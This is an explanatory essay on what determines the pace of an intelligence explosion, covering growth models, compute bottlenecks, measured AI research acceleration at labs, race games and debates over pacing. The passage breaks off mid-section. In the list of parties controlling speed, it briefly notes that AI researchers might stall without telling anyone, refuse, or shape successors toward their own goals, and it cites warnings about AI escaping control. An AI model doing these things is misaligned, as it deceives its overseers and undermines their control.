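# Who sets the speed of an intelligence explosion: the choices and incentives of people and AI systems

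## What sets the speed of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates as a result. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained a thought experiment for decades. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and economists had begun to estimate whether the process could sustain itself. Much of the debate is about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them.

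The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on technical factors, such as how hard the next improvement is to find, how much computing power the search takes, and how long a new model takes to train. It also depends on people's choices. A company can start on its next model as soon as it can or wait, and a government can limit the computing power used for research. AI systems' choices may also affect the speed once they do most of the research, since they can do it well or badly. Economists call a quantity endogenous when the parties inside a process determine it. The speed of an intelligence explosion is at least partly endogenous, and people who study it disagree about how much.

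### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points to a step that Good left implicit, in which the process repeats and each system designs a successor that is better at design work than itself.

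Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, repeated over generations. A program can rewrite itself, but more often an AI system helps to build a separate model, its successor, by writing training code, running experiments or preparing data. Ord applies the term to everything from a little help with human research to research that AI does alone. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human taking part. "Full" recursive self-improvement is a clearer name for that case.

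Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. A machine can be better than people at designing machines and still make slower and slower progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out Good's sentence because even full automation of research does not guarantee acceleration. Two equations show why.

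### A model with two equations

Let S be the capability of the best AI systems, and let R be all the research that has ever gone into AI, added up. Suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r measures how well research pays. If r is 1, twice the total research gives twice the capability. If r is 2 it gives four times the capability, and if r is one half, only about 1.4 times. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, at a rate equal to their capability (a choice of units takes care of the constant):

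dR/dt = S

Consider what happens when S doubles. Research now runs twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did. Since S = R^r, each doubling of S multiplies R by 2^(1/r), and the extra research for the next doubling grows by the same factor. Divide the work by the speed, and the next doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1 this factor is below 1, so every doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1 the doublings come at a steady beat, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1 they stretch out, and what looked like the start of an explosion fizzles.

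Here is what that does to a first doubling of 6 months:

| r | Factor | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time until the curve goes vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 4.8 | 4.2 | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 3 | 2.1 | 20.5 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 20.5 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects reality to follow the curve that far; some limit will take over first, and the model is useful if it fits a long stretch before then.

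Most of the literature writes the same model as a single equation, in which capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of capability. Differentiating S = R^r gives dS/dt = r × S^(2−1/r), so r = 2 here corresponds to a power of 1.5 in that equation. (Ord uses r for that power, but in both versions acceleration starts when r exceeds 1.) Ord objects that the power law is only a convenient choice. If capability grew at the rate S × log(S), for example, it would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. Growth can therefore accelerate without reaching a singularity, a possibility the power law excludes.

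Cunningham and colleagues estimate a quantity closely related to r, the "return to research". They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Both were roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1, which is the borderline. The data are thin and mostly come from 2024 or earlier.

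AI systems do not yet supply all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return by two terms: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on this scale the second of these terms is about 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

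This test is demanding because Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so that single upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using AI over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and got 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the gain per point less than 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably rising, and the test concerns the newest point. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak in 2025 than that it is too weak now, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

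### What can cap the pace

Ideas get harder to find. The standard way to write this down comes from the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation Ord gives as dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β). Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and β for the way the easy ideas go first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken an ever-growing research effort. AI could escape this trap because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so that L grows along with A. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β. (The two-equation model is the case where λ is 1, and r is then 1/β.)

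More researchers are of little use, though, if they all need the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analysed how a fixed stock of computing power would affect an explosion. Careful researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, so labour can partly replace computing power. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, AI labour alone can keep pushing research forward, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but only in proportion to labour's share in the research, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require proportional improvements to get easier as technology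 advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

Much therefore depends on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of it conflict. They first looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that thought and computing power replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Models had grown so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate,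 extra thinking produces no extra progress unless the number of experiments also grows.

Neither number deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations and on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that every company, in every year, used one third as much computing power for research as for training. If the ratio drifted over the decade, both estimates could be off. The conflict between them does show that the disagreement is about whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. AI systems that became better than people at drawing such lessons would weaken the limit.

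Automating only part of the work also limits the gains. Suppose the cost of training a model is initially split equally between two processes, and AI reduces the cost of only one. Even if that cost falls to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at whatever AI cannot yet do. They think AI will help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, as when making a program run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which take an expensive training run to test. The same reasoning suggests that AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics while messier abilities lag. Training data may also run short. Some algorithmic advances help only in larger models, so an AI system could discover them and still have to wait for the chips to use them.

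Ord thinks others have neglected the "generation time", which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In each trip, an AI system does research, the research goes into a new model, and the new model takes over. A singularity requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. If it could never fall below three months, there would be at most four new models a year, and there could be no singularity even if each model were a far bigger improvement than the last. Ord therefore expects that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

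More capable AI earns more money, which can pay for more chips and data. Over several years, these economic loops could lift some of the limits above. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calculation because they are slower than the research loop.

### The highest feasible speed and the chosen speed

The model and its caps assume that everyone is trying to go as fast as possible. The highest feasible speed is the pace that would result if every party put all available computing power and research effort into faster progress. The chosen speed is the pace that results from what developers, governments and AI systems decide to do, which can be at or below the highest feasible speed.

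To include this choice in the model, let u be the share of the available research capacity that the parties actually use, so that dR/dt = u × S. If u is one half, every doubling takes twice as long. With r = 2, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months instead of 6, 4.2 and 3, so progress still accelerates. To hold the doublings at a steady 6 months, the parties would have to use 71% of their capacity during the second doubling, 50% during the third and 35% during the fourth. When r is above 1, then, a fixed restraint delays the explosion, but the parties have to keep tightening it to prevent acceleration, leaving more capacity unused each time.

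Three kinds of party hold the levers:

- Developers decide how much computing power goes to research and how much to customers, how much work AI systems do unsupervised, and how soon a new model may help to build the next (a rule that sets a delay here is a waiting period).
- Governments can cap the computing power a developer spends on research, require monitoring or pauses, refuse permits for data centres, or fund and hurry the work.
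- AI systems that do the research can put in full effort, refuse, stall without telling anyone, or try to shape their successors to suit goals of their own.

Governments and the public already affect the pace, sometimes without meaning to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also distinguish the research AI could do from the research it actually does, since a company may keep people involved out of caution, because the law requires it, or because habits change slowly. Ord lists possible deliberate restraints, including a speed limit on monthly capability growth and a ban on certain methods of self-improvement. Anthropic writes that the outcome depends on whether the trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does".

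All this makes any evidence on speed harder to interpret. A measurement taken inside an AI company measures the speed the company has chosen, which depends on how it splits resources between research and customers and on its rules for supervision. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it says it expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

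### How much of the research AI does now

At Anthropic, the share of research tasks that AI carries out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

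Claude does best on experiments where the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

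AI systems are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong direction and asked Claude for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred, the results show improvement between models but are weak evidence about whether Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

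In a March 2026 poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research pressed the company on exactly what the survey had asked and how long people had spent answering. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if staff output did rise fourfold, research would speed up by less than four times, because it needs inputs other than labour, such as chips for experiments.

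The best outside measurement of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI explains about 80% of the speed-up. By simple subtraction, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

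The doubling is very uncertain. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the figure could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The speed-up comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life". Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated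 research.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October finding is based on measurement, so it seems the better guide to what had happened by then. It also shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible change in its rate of progress.

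Sceptics can also point out that progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch's capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can speed up progress as much as a feedback loop would, but its gains may then run out.

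A trend can also bend because a different company takes the lead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would happen even if each company kept growing at a constant rate. METR's figure for Anthropic may be a similarly weak guide to the whole field, given how far it drops once other companies' models are included.

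## The view that competition keeps developers near full speed

Competition is the main reason to expect developers to move nearly as fast as they can. A developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals share the safety benefits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so some of the people with the most control over the speed doubt that they can reduce it on their own.

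### Why a lead matters more when progress feeds on itself

In the two-equation model with r = 2, capability first doubles in 6 months and every later doubling is quicker. If two developers follow this curve, each doing its own research, and one is a month behind the other, the leader's systems are about 10% more capable at the start. After 15 months the lead is still one month, but the leader's systems are 40% more capable, and after 18 months they are about twice as capable as the follower's.

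In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs and finds a similar pattern. The takeoff runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three, so a lab three months behind is only halfway through when the leader finishes.

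If a lead helps a developer go faster, a month's pause sets it back further when taken early than when taken late, because the gap has longer to grow. Better models can bring in more customers, whose money buys more chips, and they can attract better researchers, so a lead of one month may grow to two. Without such an advantage, a month's pause puts a developer one month behind whenever it takes the pause.

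In Gan's model, pausing early delays a lab less than pausing late. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab is doing research, so a lab that pauses at the start gives up a month of work on relatively few chips. Gan's equations imply that pausing for the first month of the takeoff delays the finish by about 11 days, and pausing for the last month delays it by about 29. The argument against ever giving up an early month therefore needs evidence that being ahead helps a lab get further ahead.

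### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

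A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e / μ. The cut also brings a loss of ε/n, because the team is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

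s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes out above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the disaster it might cause by winning weighs less in its choice. With more enmity, losing hurts more. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

These are the chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
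|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the risk in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues did not expect. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by cutting safety, and when all the teams happen to be weak, one that has cut safety wins. If every team's skill is public, the strongest team can see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts its own safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further. The race is then very dangerous if it is close and fairly safe if there is a clear leader.

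More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that gambled. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weak teams gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

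An important limitation of the model is that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it. The model therefore leaves out the most obvious way for rivals to restrain each other, which is for one team to slow down after seeing another do so.

### A game with two developers

In a smaller example of these incentives, two developers each choose to go slow or fast. Winning is worth 100 to a developer, a rival's win is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0. The chance of disaster is 5% if both go slow, 25% if only one goes fast, and 30% if both do. If there is no disaster, two developers at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a fast one beats a slow one 90% of the time.

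If both developers go slow, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. A developer that goes fast against a slow rival can expect 0.75 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 69, while the rival can expect 21. If both go fast, each can expect 42.

| Payoff to a developer | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slow | 57 | 21 |
| It goes fast | 69 | 42 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and end up with 42 each instead of 57, and they make a disaster six times as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, a case the paper rejects.

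So far, a disaster is only as bad as getting nothing. Suppose that it counts as −100:

| Payoff to a developer | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slow | 52 | −4 |
| It goes fast | 44 | 12 |

A developer now does best by going slow if it trusts its rival to do the same. But going fast is still the best response to a rival that goes fast, so the same two developers could settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other.

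More generally, suppose a disaster has a payoff of −D. Going slow is the better reply to a slow rival if D is above 60, but to a fast rival only if D is above 420. The thresholds differ because slowing down reduces the chance of disaster from 25% to 5% when the rival is slow, but only from 30% to 25% when the rival is fast.

Both developers also have to see the danger. If one counts a disaster as −100 and the other as 0, the unworried one goes fast whatever the other does. The worried one then goes fast too, because that is worth 12 to it and going slow is worth −4. Distrust can have the same effect. Suppose both count a disaster as −100, but each thinks a win for the other would do harm and values it at −20. Against a slow rival, going fast is worth 41 and going slow 33, so both race. The incentive to race therefore depends on how bad the developers think a disaster would be, how much they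 agree about that, and how much they trust each other with a win.

### Whether a shared danger can slow the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and if it is high, only restraint can last.

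Restraint in this game needs no law or agreement. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at the pace of that research. If one gets ahead of the other, it stops at some chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. For two firms that start level, if racing would raise both their profits by 20% a year and keeping to the pace of safety research would raise them by 10%, restraint is better for both once racing carries a risk of about 10% a year. Even when the risk is higher, each firm may be tempted to break away, because it can also gain at its rival's expense.

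Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues appear to find the opposite about information, but the teams in their model choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can therefore frighten a team but cannot help it deter anyone. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether openness would help.

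*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that players will race no matter how large the disaster would be. The disaster hits everyone equally, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with being beaten. In the two-developer game, this is like assuming that slowing down against a fast rival leaves the chance of disaster at 30%, so no value of D could make restraint worthwhile. These models differ mainly in how much of the danger one developer can remove by slowing down. Slowing down probably removes very little if several others are close behind, and a lot if only the leader is near the dangerous systems.

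The incentive to race also depends on how much the loser loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a leading country and a trailing one, argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In the two-developer game, W is 0.8. If W fell below 0.5, going slow would become the best reply to a rival that goes slow, even with a disaster counted as 0. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that people overestimate the prize and forget that racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

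Gan estimates that the three labs get through the takeoff in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Gan attributes the difference to each lab wanting the prize for arriving first and bearing only part of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk if it is done before correcting the second incentive, but 65% when averaged over both orders. That average is 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% rather than 75%.

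Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs choose that speed. These figures therefore cannot show that competition makes labs go nearly four times as fast. They show only that if labs do race that fast despite that much danger, the wish to win must be a large part of the reason. For example, in Gan's case of perfect open source, every lab publishes its findings at once, so nobody can get ahead and the labs slow to the coordinated pace by themselves.

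### Motives inside the companies

These models all treat a developer as a single player who wants to win, but a company's decisions also depend on its investors, its staff and what its leaders believe about their rivals.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the stock market valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. A valuation that high depends on fast growth, so a slowdown would cost shareholders a great deal. The company began as a group of researchers worried about AI safety and now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

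Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what they expected companies to do. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The 14 core questions covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do this, and what the risks and remedies were. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

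Competition came up mainly in the answers about release. In 12 interviews, participants said companies would keep such systems to themselves to protect a competitive advantage, and in 10 they said computing power was too scarce to spend on customers. But participants in 10 interviews thought financial pressure would push companies to release them. A startup founder remarked that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", for which they have to show investors growing revenue. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the systems internal and a fifth expected a public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to reserve advanced systems increasingly for themselves.)

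Both pressures come from competition, but they have opposite effects on the speed of research. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments, so the need for revenue slows research in the short run, even if the money later pays for more chips. Gan leaves customer revenue out of what the labs are trying to maximise, and so misses this slowdown.

Researchers in six interviews raised the concentration of power. One former frontier-lab researcher feared a "winner-take-all" dynamic in which the first company to automate its research gains permanent control over the future of AI. Commercial incentives overriding safety came up in only three interviews, fewer than one might expect if commercial pressure were the researchers' main worry. But the sample is small and not random, and one author devised the categories alone. The counts show which motives came to researchers' minds, but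 they are weak evidence of how strongly each motive affects a company.

Staff ambition and anxiety are harder to measure. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, describes a "fear-greed complex" that was paralysing at Anthropic three years earlier and has since spread through the San Francisco Bay Area, where rumours of enormous funding rounds are constant. This is one former employee's impression, but it fits a labour market where researchers could become very rich if their company wins.

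Idealism can also keep developers moving fast. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes how this happened there. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good come to see keeping it ahead as altruism, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

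Zarkesh adds that this belief gives a company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because its own haste is harder to defend if they are trustworthy. The same distrust made both developers race in the two-developer game, even though both feared a disaster. Several companies can each believe they would be the safest winner, but at most one can be right. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the same justification. Leaders say they cannot stop the race but can take part more safely than others, and Soares replies that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

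In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider retreat among AI companies. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

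Even so, some developers may be willing to slow down. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training a new model) and with moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded figures on how well they predict text, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh sees this as an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on how to measure pacing. Neither step shows how much delay a company would accept if a rival were about to overtake it.

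### Whether a leader can pull its rivals towards safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition can drive safety down, but argues that a responsible company can also use competition to drive it up, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and will copy practices that attract good staff. When recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can create similar pressure.

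Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer defence, in which Amodei's examples include support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, and the delayed release of the Mythos model. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter of the comment better. In the November essay, he writes that the Race to the Top still works from behind, but less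 powerfully.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that concession to argue that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad strategy if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best current safety practice is far from good enough, especially when a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

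Other critics also grant that the strategy has had some effect. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but argues that it is racing as fast as it can towards the most capable AI it believes it can control. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its safety research and transparency, but concludes that it has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google.

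The two-developer game shows why both sides of the argument could be partly right. Suppose the Race to the Top spreads good practice and halves every chance of disaster, to 2.5% if both developers go slow, 12.5% if one goes fast and 15% if both do. If a disaster still counts as −100, going fast against a slow rival is now worth 68 and going slow is worth 56, so racing is again the better choice. Developers who would have raced anyway are better off, because their chance of disaster falls from 30% to 15%, but developers who would both have gone slow are worse off, because theirs rises from 5% to 15%. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger if the race was going to happen regardless than if the companies could have agreed to slow down.

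Gan's model also suggests that more safety work is a weak substitute for slowing down. If every racing lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 4% under the common rule on speed. This result depends on Gan's assumption that extra safety research has sharply diminishing returns. A safety breakthrough that rivals could easily copy would reduce the risk more.

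The dispute became very public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers say the company has presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

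The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes them as a rare coalition, and they do want very different things. Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, says they are united by alarm at a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The statement does not ask for a slower pace, so it is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for slowing down. Amodei still rejects a pause, but in his November essay he does call for legislation to set speed limits, because he thinks developers now need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

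## The view that people should hold the speed down, and how far

The main reason to want a slower intelligence explosion is that safety work takes time, and faster progress leaves less time for it between one dangerous system and the next. People who accept this still disagree about how far to slow down. Amodei would keep building AI at a reduced pace, while others want developers to stop until governments have reached an agreement. Critics of both plans argue that long delays lead to more deaths and can make the eventual explosion faster. The right amount of slowing depends largely on how quickly extra time reduces the danger.

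### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were calling for a pause, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares looking for alignment problems in them (ways in which an AI system's goals depart from what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

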